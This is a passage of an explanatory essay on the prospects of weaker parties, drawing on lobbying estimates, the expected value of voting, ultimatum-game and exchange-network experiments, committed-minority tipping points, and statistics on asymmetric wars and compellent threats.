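Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. When both sides lobbied, about 20% of their effects cancelled out. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, and a 0.05-point shift in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $250,000. The coalitions' estimated net returns on lobbying averaged 137% to 152%, after allowing for how rivals would have reacted if a coalition had not lobbied.

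The small effect is easier to trust than the large return, which depends partly on the assumption that firms spend sensibly. If firms lobbied mostly out of habit, the model would still assign the policies a high value to them. The estimates get some support from the policies that stated how much public money they would provide. These averaged $736 million, close to the model's $770 million for policies that directly affected the renewables coalition. The study covers only proposals that reached Congress, so it misses any lobbying that kept an idea from being introduced.

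In the model, money has rapidly diminishing returns, which might seem to help poor groups. Under the most favourable conditions, an opponent who spends $1,000 lowers a policy's chance by 0.12 percentage points, and one who spends $3 million lowers it by 1.2 points, although the confidence interval for the larger figure includes zero. Spending 3,000 times as much has about ten times the effect. The contest therefore has very low decisiveness, with an exponent of 0.29, compared with 1 or 4 in Hirshleifer's examples.

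A poor group may not be able to count on this. The estimates come from coalitions that spent tens of millions of dollars, so the figure for $1,000 is an extrapolation. Each coalition also pays an entry cost before its spending has any effect. Kang suggests that only certain firms may have such easy access to legislators. The top tenth of energy firms and associations accounted for 76% of the sector's lobbying spending.

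A poor group may also have too little at stake to justify acting. For a village that stands to lose $50,000, a shift of 0.05 percentage points in the probability of that loss is worth only $25. The argument is stronger for those who have a lot to gain or who act on behalf of many people.

Groups that want to block a change have better prospects. By Kang's estimates, spending $3 million in support of a policy raises its chance of enactment by at most 0.05 points, much less than the same sum spent against it can lower that chance. A policy has to pass every stage from committee to president, so its opponents need to win at only one, like the attacker in a weakest-link contest. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a similar asymmetry for a 2009 American climate bill, where lobbying was more effective when it came from firms that expected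 to lose from the bill.

Voting suits people without money better, because it mostly takes time and a rich person's ballot counts no more than a poor neighbour's. But money still buys influence over elections. Neyman guesses that a campaign can gain an extra swing-state vote for about $1,000, so a donor with $1 million would have the effect of a thousand voters. The expected-value argument may give both the donor and the voter a reason to act, but the donor still has far more influence.

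### Backing the wrong side, acting needlessly and being punished

The figures so far hold only if the voter has picked the better side. Let q be the chance that she has, and suppose the wrong choice does as much harm as the right one does good. The expected benefit is then 2q − 1 times as large. The $250 in Edlin and colleagues' example falls to $150 if she is 80% likely to be right, to $50 at 60%, and to zero at 50%.

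In an evenly split election, about half the voters are mistaken about which candidate is better for everyone, so a confident voter needs some reason to think she is better informed than other voters. Edlin and colleagues measure the benefit as the voter sees it, which may explain why people vote but doesn't show that their votes do good. Barnett avoids the problem by considering only well-informed voters. A weaker party defending its own interests is often less uncertain about which outcome is better. Villagers, for example, usually know whether a dam would flood their houses.

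An act also adds less if someone else might have done it anyway. The voting calculation already allows for this, because it counts a vote only when everyone else's votes are tied. Other acts need a separate estimate. If a charity pays for a court case that another charity had a 70% chance of funding, it adds on average only 30% of a court case, plus whatever the second charity does with the money it saved. When people stay at home because they expect others to vote, each remaining vote is more likely to decide the election. In Edlin and colleagues' model, this keeps turnout from collapsing.

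The risk of retaliation can easily outweigh a small chance of success. Suppose signing a petition gives one person a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning something worth £1 million to her community, an expected gain of £100. If the government has a 1 in 100 chance of singling her out for a punishment as bad as losing £50,000, her expected loss is £500. The government can punish her even if the petition is far from the threshold for success. Secrecy removes this risk, as Schelling's example of the secret ballot showed, and the risk falls as more people sign. If the police can punish only 50 people and 10,000 sign, each faces a risk of 1 in 200.

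### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some people accept the arithmetic and still think it absurd to act on a 1 in 100 million chance. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this worry. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of a good enough outcome over any certain, modest benefit.

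Barnett quotes Derek Parfit's objection to the obvious remedy, which is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Parfit describes engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If ten reactors each have 1,000 parts, and each part has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will be a catastrophe about every 100 days.

Parfit's example involves a small risk that people run many times, but a cutoff also causes problems in single choices. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone who is certain to get a good outcome is offered a trade that multiplies its value by ten but cuts its probability by a thousandth. Most people would accept. After 10,000 such trades, they would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of something unimaginably good, and after 20,000, about 1 in 500 million.

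Someone who rejects this conclusion must either refuse a trade at some point, giving up a vastly better prize to avoid a minute extra risk, or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that avoiding fanaticism has further odd results, such as making the right choice depend on distant events that the choice cannot affect. Every option therefore has a drawback, and people can reasonably disagree about which is worst.

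The case for voting doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The population limits how much good a vote can do, and past elections provide evidence about its chance of mattering. Edlin and colleagues count more than 500 congressional elections in a century with margins below 1,000 votes. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal has no comparable record for judging whether the mugger will keep his promise. A weaker party should be most suspicious when nobody can check the probability and the promised benefit grows each time someone questions it.

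### What to estimate before acting

The table lists the estimates the argument needs. In one example, a fisherman who cares about everyone in his village equally is deciding whether to file an objection to a new harbour rule.

| What to estimate | The fisherman's estimate | Expected value so far |
|---|---|---|
| The total gain to everyone affected if the decision changes | £2 million | |
| The chance that this one act tips the decision, given how close the threshold is | 1 in 2,000 | £1,000 |
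| The chance that someone else would have done it anyway | 50% | £500 |
| The chance that the change would be for the better | 80% | £300 |
| The cost of acting | £50 | £250 |
| The chance and cost of retaliation | 1 in 500 of losing a £100,000 licence | £50 |

He also has to ask what evidence he has for the 1 in 2,000 estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 3,000, he loses £50 on average by filing the objection.

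## Laboratory experiments on unequal power

The models so far mostly assume that people care only about their own payoffs and correctly work out their best move. Laboratory experiments show how closely real people fit these assumptions.

Many of these experiments build on the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the recipient, accepts or refuses. If the recipient refuses, both get nothing. Purely selfish players would settle on the smallest possible offer, as in the earlier example of a stronger party that offered 1 out of 100. In practice, allocators usually offer close to half, and recipients often refuse offers below 30%.

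In the dictator game, recipients cannot refuse the allocator's decision, and allocators typically give away 20% to 30%. The right to refuse therefore helps recipients, although they lose money whenever they use it. Since allocators still give when recipients cannot refuse, fear of refusal is not the only reason for their generosity.

Fear of rejection affects some allocators more than others. van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, first asked students to choose between several ways of sharing points with a stranger. They called students "prosocial" if they mostly chose equal shares, and "proself" if they mostly chose the most points for themselves or the biggest lead over the stranger. Each student then divided 100 chips with a recipient. The chips were worth twice as much to the student as to the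 recipient, so an equal split of the money would have given the recipient 67 chips. When recipients knew about the difference in value, both groups offered between 57 and 60 chips on average. When recipients didn't know, prosocial students offered an average of 56 and proself students 43.

### Weakening the right to refuse

Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and fairness in a modified ultimatum game*, designed a game in which the recipient's power can be set anywhere between its levels in the ultimatum and dictator games. If the recipient refuses, each player gets their proposed share multiplied by a fraction Suleiman called delta. A delta of 0 gives the ultimatum game and a delta of 1 gives the dictator game. If delta is 0.9 and the allocator proposes to keep 70 and give 30, a refusal leaves the allocator with 63 and the recipient with 27.

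A selfish recipient would accept any positive offer as long as delta is below 1, so standard theory predicts the same tiny offer at every such delta. Suleiman found instead that allocators offered less as delta rose. Van Dijk and colleagues later compared a delta of 0 with a delta of 0.9 among 160 students, who again had 100 chips to divide.

| Average offer out of 100 | Refusal leaves both with nothing | Refusal costs both 10% |
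|---|---|---|
| Prosocial students | 48 | 45 |
| Proself students | 46 | 32 |
| All students | 47 | 39 |

The proself students knew that recipients would dislike their low offers and might well refuse them. But they had little to fear from a refusal, because an allocator who proposed to keep 68 chips would still have 61 afterward.

Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) found in *Less power or powerless?* that offers dropped as the balance of power shifted towards the allocator, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. Their explanation is that allocators see a recipient with a little power as an opponent, but feel responsible for one with none. People in the recipient's position did not expect this. They preferred more power to less, and especially wanted to avoid having none.

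The rise in offers is an unreliable protection for the weak because it depends on the stronger side's conscience and may not appear in every setting. People usually give 20% to 30% in dictator games, less than the 39% that van Dijk and colleagues' students offered when a refusal cost them only a tenth. The comparison is rough, since the experiments had different participants and instructions, but it suggests that a recipient's powerlessness alone doesn't guarantee generosity.

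In the experiments in *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* (2011), recipients were also more likely to lie to get a better offer when they had little power, because they worried about receiving a bad one. Allocators in a weak position made higher offers rather than lying more.

### When a poor alternative is worse than none

Negotiators with a slight advantage can also make mistakes that cause them to do worse than those with none. In *Anchors weigh more than power*, Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) asked 101 people about negotiating over a job, and 92% said they would rather have an unattractive alternative offer than no alternative. They then ran several experiments in which sellers had no other offer, a poor one or a good one.

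| What the seller was negotiating | No alternative | Poor alternative | Good alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price asked for a used CD | $7.61 | $4.57 | $11.02 |
| First salary asked for a job | $59,610 | $54,705 | $74,633 |
| Final price of a mug | €7.79 | €3.73 | not tested |
| Final price of an antique sugar bowl | €619 | €430 | €658 |

Forty-two pairs of students negotiated face to face over the price of a mug that they knew sold for €8.90 in shops. Before each negotiation, an accomplice of the experimenters telephoned the seller and either offered €1.50 or said he wasn't interested. Sellers who received the offer felt more powerful than those who didn't, but they sold the mug for less than half the price the others got.

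Schaerer and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. A seller with an offer of €1.50 starts from that figure and asks for too little, while a seller with no offer starts from what the mug is worth. The experimenters had told the sellers whose sugar-bowl prices appear in the table to think about their alternatives. When they told other sellers to think about their ideal price, those with a poor alternative got €581, which was no longer statistically significantly different from the €678 that those with none got. A weaker party can therefore avoid much of this loss by deciding what it wants before considering its alternatives.

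The finding about first offers has held up in at least one replication. In *Replication of Anchors Weigh More Than Power*, Brucks repeated the CD experiment with 143 people. They asked for $7.58 on average when they had no alternative and $4.79 when they had a poor one. *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* extends the idea, arguing that several alternatives can distort a negotiator's judgement more than one.

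However, the advantage of having no alternative shrank against a strong opponent. In another version of the CD experiment, sellers learned that the buyer could get the CD elsewhere for $5. Sellers with no alternative asked for $5.36, while those with a poor alternative asked for $4.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every pair in the face-to-face experiments also reached a deal, so no one lost a deal by asking for too much. The experimenters always had the seller speak first, which people without alternatives may be reluctant to do.

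### Refusing as a group

In the ultimatum game, a single recipient can leave the allocator with nothing by refusing the offer. People facing a ruler or an employer usually have to act together, and each is tempted to let the others take the risk. *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (Gordon and Puurtinen, 2025) examines this problem using a game played by 256 students in Finland.

The students played in fixed groups of four. In each round, one of them, the proposer, divided 100 points, giving the three responders equal shares of at least 10 each. Each responder could then put up to 10 points into a pot. The bigger the pot, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything for that round. Responders never got back what they put in, but they kept the rest of their points whether or not the proposer lost.

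In the easy version, a small pot gave a good chance of success. In the hard version, success was likely only if all three paid the maximum. In a fourth version, responders had no way to resist.

| Resistance | Points offered to the three responders together | Successful attempts per group | Proposer's earnings per round | Each responder's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | none | 50 | 16.6 |
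| Hard | 52 | 0.3 | 48 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 63 | 4.3 | 32 | 18.6 |
| Easy | 66 | 6.0 | 22 | 19.9 |

Proposers in the easy version shared more even before anyone had used the pot. In the round when they learned about it, they offered 67 points, compared with 49 where resistance was impossible. This fits the idea that a credible threat can work without being carried out, although responders in the easy version still carried it out fairly often.

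Responders who had only a hard way to resist earned about two points less than those who had none. Their proposers offered hardly any more, and they tried to resist about a quarter of the time, spending around 8 points on each attempt and almost always failing. The difference is small compared with how much earnings varied, so it may be due to chance. But the explanation is plausible, because people for whom resistance is expensive may spend a lot on it and achieve little. Over time, these responders also came to put up with lower offers.

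A right to refuse can make people more willing to deal with someone who has power over them. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) let 84 students choose between dividing 20 chips themselves and letting a partner divide 60. Students were much more willing to let the partner decide if they could later halve or cancel what the partner proposed. In a second experiment, the partners mostly divided the chips fairly whether or not the student had this right. The right reassured the weaker side more than it restrained the stronger one, so a stronger party that wants cooperation has a reason to grant it.

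### Going elsewhere

In their outside-option experiment, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested whether a poor alternative helps a bargainer when both sides know about it. Students in pairs took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by a tenth after each refusal. The second player could leave and take a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4.

If neither player could leave, the theory of alternating offers would give the second player about £3.30. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative of £2 should not change that share, because it is worth less, while an alternative of £4 should raise the share to £4. If the second player instead received the value of the alternative plus half of what remained, the share would be £4.50 with the £2 alternative and £5.50 with the £4 alternative. The results were closer to the outside-option principle, with little or no benefit from an alternative too low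 to be worth taking.

The alternatives in that experiment were fixed sums, but in exchange-network experiments a person's alternative is to deal with someone else, who also has alternatives. Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook began this work with *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). Participants negotiated with a few others by computer and could see only their own part of the network. Some positions in the network brought better deals, even when the people in them didn't know they had an advantage.

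The simplest case is a line of three people, A, B and C. B can trade with A or C, but A and C can't trade with each other. Each trade creates 24 points for the two traders to share, and each person can make only one trade per round. So either A or C gets nothing in every round, and whoever missed out has reason to offer B a better deal next time. B's share usually rises to most of the 24 points. Nobody starts with more money or skill, so B's advantage comes entirely from being able to choose between A and C.

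Being in the middle isn't always an advantage, though. Suppose five people, A, B, C, D and E, are in a line and can trade only with their neighbours. C is the most central, but B and D can always find a partner, because A can trade only with B, and E only with D. C has to compete with A for B and with E for D. Cook, Emerson and two colleagues reported in 1983 that the people next to the centre held the power in such a network, so counting each person's steps to everyone else would not have identified who was powerful.

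In the 1978 experiment, people in strong positions used their power less when concerns about fairness arose or when they had committed to a regular partner. Both could help a weaker party, but both depend on the stronger one not looking for better offers elsewhere.

Cook and Mary Gillmore later tested Emerson's idea that weak parties can restore the balance by joining forces. The strong person's advantage disappeared when everyone who depended on that person formed a single coalition, but it remained if even one of them stayed out, because the strong person could still trade with whoever was outside. This agrees with the earlier calculation for nine suppliers, in which one defector could ruin the bloc.

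Looking strong can be a handicap when others are choosing allies. In the 1950s the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had groups of three race around a board. All three moved by the same roll of a die, multiplied by 3 for one player and by 2 for the other two. If nobody formed an alliance, the player with the 3 always won, but any two players could combine their multipliers and win together. The player with the 3 was so no more useful as an ally than either of the others, and would have been in two thirds of the alliances if people had picked partners at random. That player was in only 29% of them, because the two players with a 2 usually joined up against the one who looked strongest.

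### Fighting with fewer resources

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people that tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains by fighting harder. Players had unequal resources in some of the experiments. The results supported the paradox, so it doesn't depend on players being able to solve the model's equations.

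The experiments can't show how often real conflicts meet the paradox's conditions, because the experimenters built the model's assumptions into the rules. Another reason a bigger budget can make people fight less hard is that winning matters less to someone who already has plenty.

### Committed minorities

A minority can also change what a much larger group does without offering or threatening anything. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, pairs of members looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

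The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Minorities below about a quarter of the group failed, while those that reached a quarter converted most or all of the others, and in one case a single extra person was enough to change the result.

A simple model shows how the change can be so sudden. Suppose each ordinary member remembers what the last 12 partners typed, uses whichever name was more common, and tosses a coin if there was a tie. If 20% of the group always use the new name, only about 2% of the others will be using it at any time, because few of them meet enough committed members. If 25% always use it, enough others switch early on to convert more people, and the new name spreads to the whole group. The few members who bring the committed share up to 25% therefore matter far more than the first few who commit.

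The threshold of a quarter depends on the model's assumptions, and it changes if people have shorter memories or follow a rule that makes them slower to switch. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play a similar naming game. The language models also settled on shared names without central direction, and committed minorities could overturn those names. The size of minority needed varied widely, depending on which language model made up the group and which name the group already used.

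In both experiments, the majority had little reason to resist except habit, because any name worked as well as another if everyone used it. By contrast, a minority that wants landowners to give up land is asking the majority or its leaders to accept a loss. The committed members were also safe from punishment, and in the first experiment they were accomplices who did not need to earn money by matching their partners. The results therefore apply best to customs that people follow mainly because others do. The minorities in both experiments were also weaker only in number. The language models in each group were copies of one another, so none had to persuade a more capable opponent.

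### Larger stakes and looser rules

People may refuse a few dollars out of annoyance, but they couldn't afford to refuse a month's wages for that reason. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) noted in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* that players in published ultimatum experiments had typically divided $10 or less. When the researchers raised the sum to $100, offers hardly changed.

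Much larger sums made a difference, though. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in poor villages in north-east India with sums from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was worth several months' wages. Their instructions encouraged low offers so that they could see how recipients responded to them. As the sums grew, refusals almost disappeared. Even a small share of 20,000 rupees was too much for a villager to turn down out of pride. The right to refuse gives the least bargaining power to people who badly need what the other side is offering, and an allocator who knows this can offer less.

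Inequality can also weaken people's concern for fairness over time. *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* reports an ultimatum experiment in which participants began with large and very unequal sums. They cared about fairness at first. As they repeated the game, the rich players became more selfish, partly because they came to feel that they deserved more, and the poor players learned to tolerate this selfishness. A single round of the game may therefore overstate how well fairness protects the poor in a long relationship.

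Many psychology experiments on power provide little evidence about how two unequal parties deal with each other. In *Rival or comrade?* (2022), Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Of the 279 that created power differences experimentally and did not also measure power, 58% set only the acting person's power and left the other person's unspecified. These experiments may show how feeling powerful changes someone's behaviour, but they can't show how that behaviour depends on what the other side can do.

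The experimenter also protects the weaker player in ways that few weaker parties can count on outside the laboratory. An allocator in the ultimatum game can't take the money after a refusal, punish the recipient or return next week with a worse offer. If the allocator could ignore a refusal and keep the money, the game would become the dictator game, where the recipient gets only what the allocator chooses to give. In most of these games, the stronger player also has only a better role or a few times as many resources, far from the 100-to-1 gaps in the contest models.

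## Statistical records of wars, threats and uprisings

The weaker players in the laboratory risked a few dollars, under rules that the experimenter enforced. Governments that receive an ultimatum and crowds that face an army risk far more, and political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of such conflicts. In some the weaker party is resisting a demand, as Melos did, and in others it is making one, as a crowd does when it tells a president to resign. Success at resisting demands is poor evidence about success at imposing them, because a party that can make conquest more trouble than it is worth may still have no way to make others do what it wants.

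### How often the weaker side wins a war

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share of victories rose from each half-century to the next.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

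These are mostly wars of resistance. Another political scientist, T. V. Paul, found only twenty wars between 394 BC and 1993 that the weaker side started, and eleven of those are among Arreguín-Toft's cases.

Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001), the article that preceded the book, gives the figures for Vietnam. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. With the American figure halved, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

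Many of the other wars were much less lopsided. Because the measure multiplies two quantities, a state with a little over three times as many people and three times as many soldiers as its opponent qualifies. The measure also leaves out wealth, weapons and training, so the article's list of cases includes some wars that few people would call victories of the weak. It records China's defeats by Britain and France in the Second Opium War and by Japan in 1895 as losses for the strong side.

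Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so the 28.5% is closer to the share of wars that the strong side failed to win than to the share that the weak side won.

### Matched and opposed strategies

Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcome of a war to how the two sides' strategies combine. A strong attacker can go after the enemy's army, or it can use what he calls barbarism, which means breaking the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians. A weak defender can meet the attack with regular troops, or it can avoid battle and wear the attacker down by guerrilla warfare. He calls attacking the army and defending with regular troops direct strategies, and barbarism and guerrilla warfare indirect ones.

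If both sides fight directly, nothing shields the weaker army from the stronger one. If both fight indirectly, the attacker destroys the shelter and civilian support that guerrillas depend on. Russia fought the Murids of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and eventually cut down so much of Chechnya's forest that its heavy artillery could reach their mountain strongholds. Arreguín-Toft expects the strong side to win quickly when the two sides' strategies match in either of these ways. When the strategies are opposed, as when an army built for big battles chases guerrillas, the war drags on and the strong side's public or elite may tire of it. In his data, opposed wars lasted 4.9 years on average and matched wars lasted 2.7.

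Adrien Schu's critical review for the French Ministry of Defence, *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), reproduces the book's main table, in which the weaker side won 23% of 151 matched wars and 64% of 22 opposed ones. The second figure represents only 14 victories, and if three of those had been coded as defeats, the weaker side would have won just half of the opposed wars. The coding also took some judgement. Several strategies were in use at once in Vietnam, and Arreguín-Toft classed the whole war as opposed because he thought the fight between the American army and the guerrillas had decided it. The gap between matched and opposed wars was even larger when he counted the phases of each war separately.

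The weaker side won about 35 of the matched wars (23%), so most of its victories came in wars that the theory predicted it would lose.

The theory explains the trend less well. Arreguín-Toft argues that after 1945 weak actors copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods while the great powers built tank armies for a war in Europe, so opposed wars became more common. Opposed wars did rise from 6% of the total in 1800–49 to 22% after 1950. But Schu points out that the weaker side's share of victories in matched wars rose too, from 7% to 32%. If that share had stayed at 7%, and the weaker side had won 64% of opposed wars throughout, the spread of opposed wars would have raised its overall share of victories from about 10% to about 20%, well short of the 51% in the table. Something else must account for most of the rise. Nationalism, the spread of modern small arms and superpower support for each other's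 enemies may each have contributed, but these data can't separate their effects.

### Mack's argument from stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack had explained the same upsets by an asymmetry of stakes. Because only the weaker side is fighting for its survival, the stronger side's voters, or rival members of its elite, eventually question why the war should continue. The weaker side doesn't have to win any battles if it can hold out until then. In the contest models, too, the richer side held back when it had better uses for its resources.

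Arreguín-Toft makes three objections to Mack's account. A strong state can convince itself that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899, when it believed that the route to India, and therefore the empire, depended on the Cape. The account doesn't explain why some unequal wars end in weeks and others last for years. And if inequality of power produces inequality of stakes, the weaker side's success rate shouldn't have changed so much while the inequality of power stayed roughly the same.

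The last objection is a good one, but the two wars that the book studies most closely fit Mack's theory better than Arreguín-Toft's. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the United States had beaten the North Vietnamese militarily by 1969. North Vietnam then waited, correctly expecting American opinion to force a withdrawal. In Afghanistan, the Soviet army turned to barbarism against guerrillas, so the two sides' strategies matched, but it still withdrew without winning. Schu finds the Afghan case as awkward for Arreguín-Toft's theory as the Vietnamese one, and concludes that the two sides' willingness to go on fighting decided the war in Vietnam.

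Willingness is hard to measure before a war, though. An analyst who infers it from who gave up first can explain away any failed prediction by citing weak will, which was Baldwin's complaint. The strong side's aims are easier to check in advance. Patricia Sullivan found in 2007 that powerful states are more likely to fail when their goal requires the weaker side's cooperation than when they can achieve it by force alone. An army needs a great deal of consent to govern a province, for example, but none to destroy a government's tanks.

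### The fights that nobody recorded

A list of wars contains only the disputes in which both sides chose to fight. Suppose a strong state makes demands on 100 weaker ones. In a war, 80 of them would each have a 5% chance of holding out, and the other 20 would each have a 50% chance. If all 100 fought, 14 would hold out on average.

Suppose 100 weak states face demands from stronger ones, and each has some idea of its chances in a war. The 80 with poor prospects give in, and the other 20 fight. Ten of those 20 win, so a historian who counts wars finds that the weak win half of them. A government that resisted because of this figure could be making a terrible mistake, since most of the weak states in this example would lose 19 times out of 20.

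A list of wars can also understate the weaker side's success. Suppose the strong state foresees trouble and drops its demands on the 20 states that could put up a good fight, while the other 80 all resist. The weaker side then wins 4 wars out of 80, or 5%, but gets its way in 24 disputes out of 100. The list leaves out the 20 disputes in which the weaker state was strong enough to deter an attack.

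Either kind of selection could by itself raise the weaker side's share of victories, even if weak states had not become better at fighting. The share would rise if weak states with no hope of winning became more likely to surrender early, or if great powers lost interest in easy conquests.

In practice, weaker states seem to time their challenges to stronger ones. Kim and James (2016), in *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry*, studied military disputes from 1946 to 2000 and found that weaker states dissatisfied with the international order were more likely to challenge the United States when it was busy with another war. They also argue that when a weak state challenges a strong one, observers can reasonably infer that it has some advantage they can't see. A state without such an advantage shouldn't expect the same results.

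Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated several studies of civil war with a new list of cases and found that important results depended heavily on how researchers coded the wars, including what they counted as one.

### When the strong make threats

Records of threats include some disputes that records of wars miss, because the target can give in without a war. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Such threats are called compellent, while a deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from starting something new. The target complied in full in 87 cases (41%).

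| Who made the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A state that spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| A state that spent less | 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear power threatening a state without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Any other state | 177 | 46% |

Stronger states' threats failed more often than weaker states' did, but this doesn't show that strength is a handicap. A weak state presumably makes a military threat only when it has good reason to expect success, and it may ask for less. Some of the strong states' easiest successes are also missing from the record, because a target that gives in after a private request never receives an explicit threat.

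After a threat fails, a challenger may still take what it wants by force, as the United States and its allies did when they drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Sechser recorded those outcomes separately, so the 36% measures how often weaker targets gave in to a threat, not how often the others kept what they were defending.

### Refusing today to avoid a demand tomorrow

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models why targets refuse demands. Suppose a strong state wants as much as it can get of a territory worth 100, and would have a 0.6 probability of winning all of it in a war. Fighting would bring losses worth 15 to the strong state, 5 to a tough target and 15 to a fragile one. The strong state doesn't know which kind of target it faces.

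A fragile target expects 40 − 15 = 25 from a war, so it would give up as much as 75 to avoid one. A tough target expects 35, so it would give up no more than 65. The strong state can demand 65 and be sure of getting it, or demand 75 and have to fight if the target is tough. Fighting is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the strong state, so demanding 75 has the higher expected value if the chance that the target is tough is below one third.

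Now suppose the strong state may later make a similar demand over something else. The second dispute is worth 60% as much as the first, because it comes later and may never happen. A fragile target that gives in now will face a demand for 75 next time. If it fights, the strong state will think it is tough and demand only 65. The difference of 10 is worth 6 today, so the fragile target refuses any first demand above 69, although it would accept 75 if it were sure that no other demand would follow.

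A strong state that understands this can lower its demand to 69 or offer something in return. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong states are especially likely to misjudge how far to adjust. Their strength makes it harder to see how much a concession would damage the target's reputation, so they offer too little compensation.

The model also shows why strong states' threats can fail without any misjudgement. Suppose the strong state becomes stronger, so that it wins with probability 0.7 at a cost of only 10, and the target's costs double to 10 if it is tough and 30 if it is not. The safe demand is now 80 and the risky one 100. The risky demand is the better choice as long as the chance of meeting a tough target is below one half, so the strong state takes more risks and is refused more often. It is still better off on average. For the target, a reputation for toughness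 is useful mainly before the crisis begins, because it leads the strong state to ask for less. A state that quickly accepts a modest demand may therefore have had a reputation for toughness.

Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a strip of the border north of Leningrad. His negotiators tried to find out how much the Finns would concede by pointing at a map and asking whether they might give up this island or that one. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers in little more than three months, but Finland then had to cede more land than Stalin had demanded.

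### Demands that threaten survival

A weaker state has a simpler reason to refuse a demand if complying would destroy it. Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, studied 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003, and found that coercion succeeded in just over half. That rate is higher than in Sechser's data, partly because Haun counts limited uses of force as coercion as well as threats, and a state that ignores an ultimatum may comply after the first air strikes.

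Americans have done no better since. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* examines 30 crises between the United States and weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders tried coercion in 23 of them. The weaker state resisted in about half of those cases, and about half of these failures ended only in war. Threats without any use of force failed in 13 of 19 cases. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) reports that American coercion between 1991 and 2018 also failed as often as it succeeded.

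Haun argues that great powers demand too much because they can expect to gain so much from a war. They will accept a settlement instead of victory only if it gives them a lot, and a demand that large may endanger the weaker state, its regime or its leader. A government will not agree to its own end under threat while it can still fight. The Bosnian Serbs refused to give up territory until they had already lost it on the battlefield. Syria, by contrast, pulled its forces out of Jordan within days in 1970, because leaving put nothing vital at risk and it might have lost its air force by staying. Exceptions to this pattern include Czechoslovakia, which gave up part of its homeland to Germany without a fight, and the Baltic states, which yielded to the Soviet Union.

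Haun thinks concern for survival explains refusals better than fear of further demands. Great powers, he says, have often found ways to reassure a target, such as acting through a coalition, bringing in a third power or carrying out the agreement in small steps. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. Finland's border defences, for example, mattered to its survival because of what the Soviet Union might demand once it held them. The clearest evidence against Haun would be a case where a weak state refused a trivial demand only because it feared the next one.

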